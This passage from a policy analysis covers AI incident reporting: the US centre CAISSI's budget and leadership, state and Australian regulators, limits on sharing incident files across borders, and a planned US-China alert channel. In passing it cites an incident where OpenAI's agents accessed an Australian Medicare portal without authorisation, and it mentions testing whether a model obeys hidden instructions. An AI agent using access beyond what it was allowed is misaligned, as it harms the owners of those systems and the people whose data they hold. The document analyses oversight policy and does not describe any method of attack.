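Any of these designs depends on who runs it, and the American body with the most relevant expertise has a small budget and unstable leadership. CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Its director left within days in April, the replacement left after a few months, and the head of its parent institute is now also its acting director, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

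As a rough guide, if a specialist costs $250,000 a year including overheads, $10 million pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computing. If the centre had to examine 300 serious incidents a year, and each took one person two weeks, it would need about 13 of those 40. It could probably manage the incident file, but it would have fewer people to test models.

The Associated Press also reported, based on anonymous accounts from two former officials, that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings in deference to the industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, objects to treating model safety as a national security matter, which he says favours secrecy and overshadows consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Others say a centre close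 to the president would gain prominence and perhaps money.

Both sides have a point, but the halted publications are stronger evidence than the reporting line. By August, Congress was asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. The new reporting line appears to be more recent than the halt, so it probably didn't cause it. Outsiders can no longer check the centre's work, and moving the centre further from the White House would not by itself bring the reports back. A law requiring an annual public summary would address this more directly. California's law requires one from 2027, with anonymised totals.

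The other candidates have gaps too. California's Office of Emergency Services mainly handles disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires, while New York's office belongs to a department that already receives cyber incident reports from banks and insurers. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, Australia's AI Safety Institute is part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, and the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people able to investigate incidents. An independent regulator without staff who can read an agent's logs would have to rely on the developer's account of them.

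### What can cross a border

OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare portal by writing to a generic government inbox that staff check once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). Each country could fix this by publishing one address for urgent AI incidents, but sharing the files behind an alert is harder.

| Information | Can regulators share it across borders today? |
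|---|---|
| Published frameworks and transparency reports | Yes, anyone can read them |
| Testing methods and general findings on capabilities | Yes, under voluntary agreements |
| Incident reports that name a company | From the EU, confidential ones need a confidentiality arrangement with the other country; from California, the law names no foreign recipients |
| California's summaries of internal-use risks | Not without another legal basis |
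| Logs containing personal data | From the EU, only under its rules on data transfers |

Existing agreements mostly cover methods and general findings. Britain and Australia have agreed to share information on emerging capabilities and risks, share testing methods, and do joint research, according to a statement from the Australian ministers Ayres and Charlton. Britain's institute also exchanges best practice through an international network, according to *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks*, a release from the UK science and technology department (DSIT). Neither text mentions companies' incident files. The two institutes could discuss how to test whether A-5 obeys hidden instructions, but the agreement alone would not entitle either to see D's report.

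California's incident reports can go to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies". That phrase probably means California's own agencies, so sending a report to New York is legally uncertain, and sending one to Brussels is more so. Regulators could use waivers instead of waiting for new laws. In merger control, companies often sign waivers that let competition authorities in different countries discuss confidential files, and the incident form could include a box for A to give the same permission. A might refuse, and its waiver could not release information that belongs to B or D's employees.

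The United States and China have promised much less. In statements from September 2026, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), they committed to a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents but did not define an incident. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the channel as a direct way for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, there was no public information on who would staff the channel, what would trigger an alert or what should follow one, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

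Experts disagree about the threshold. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. If OpenAI's agents had entered a Chinese health portal instead of the Australian one, with the same minor direct effects, a call to Beijing would be required under Triolo's threshold but not Chan's.

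Triolo also thinks each government first needs a domestic system that makes large AI companies report serious incidents. The US government cannot pass on alerts about incidents that companies have not reported to it.

Even then, distrust would limit what the two governments would share through the channel. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that at talks in Switzerland in 2024, Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Sharing details of how a model broke into a network could also show the other side how to do the same. The two governments might therefore exchange a few urgent warnings a year, with the facts needed to show that an accident was not an attack. They are unlikely to exchange usage figures, safeguard records or the names of the companies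 that rent each other's chips.
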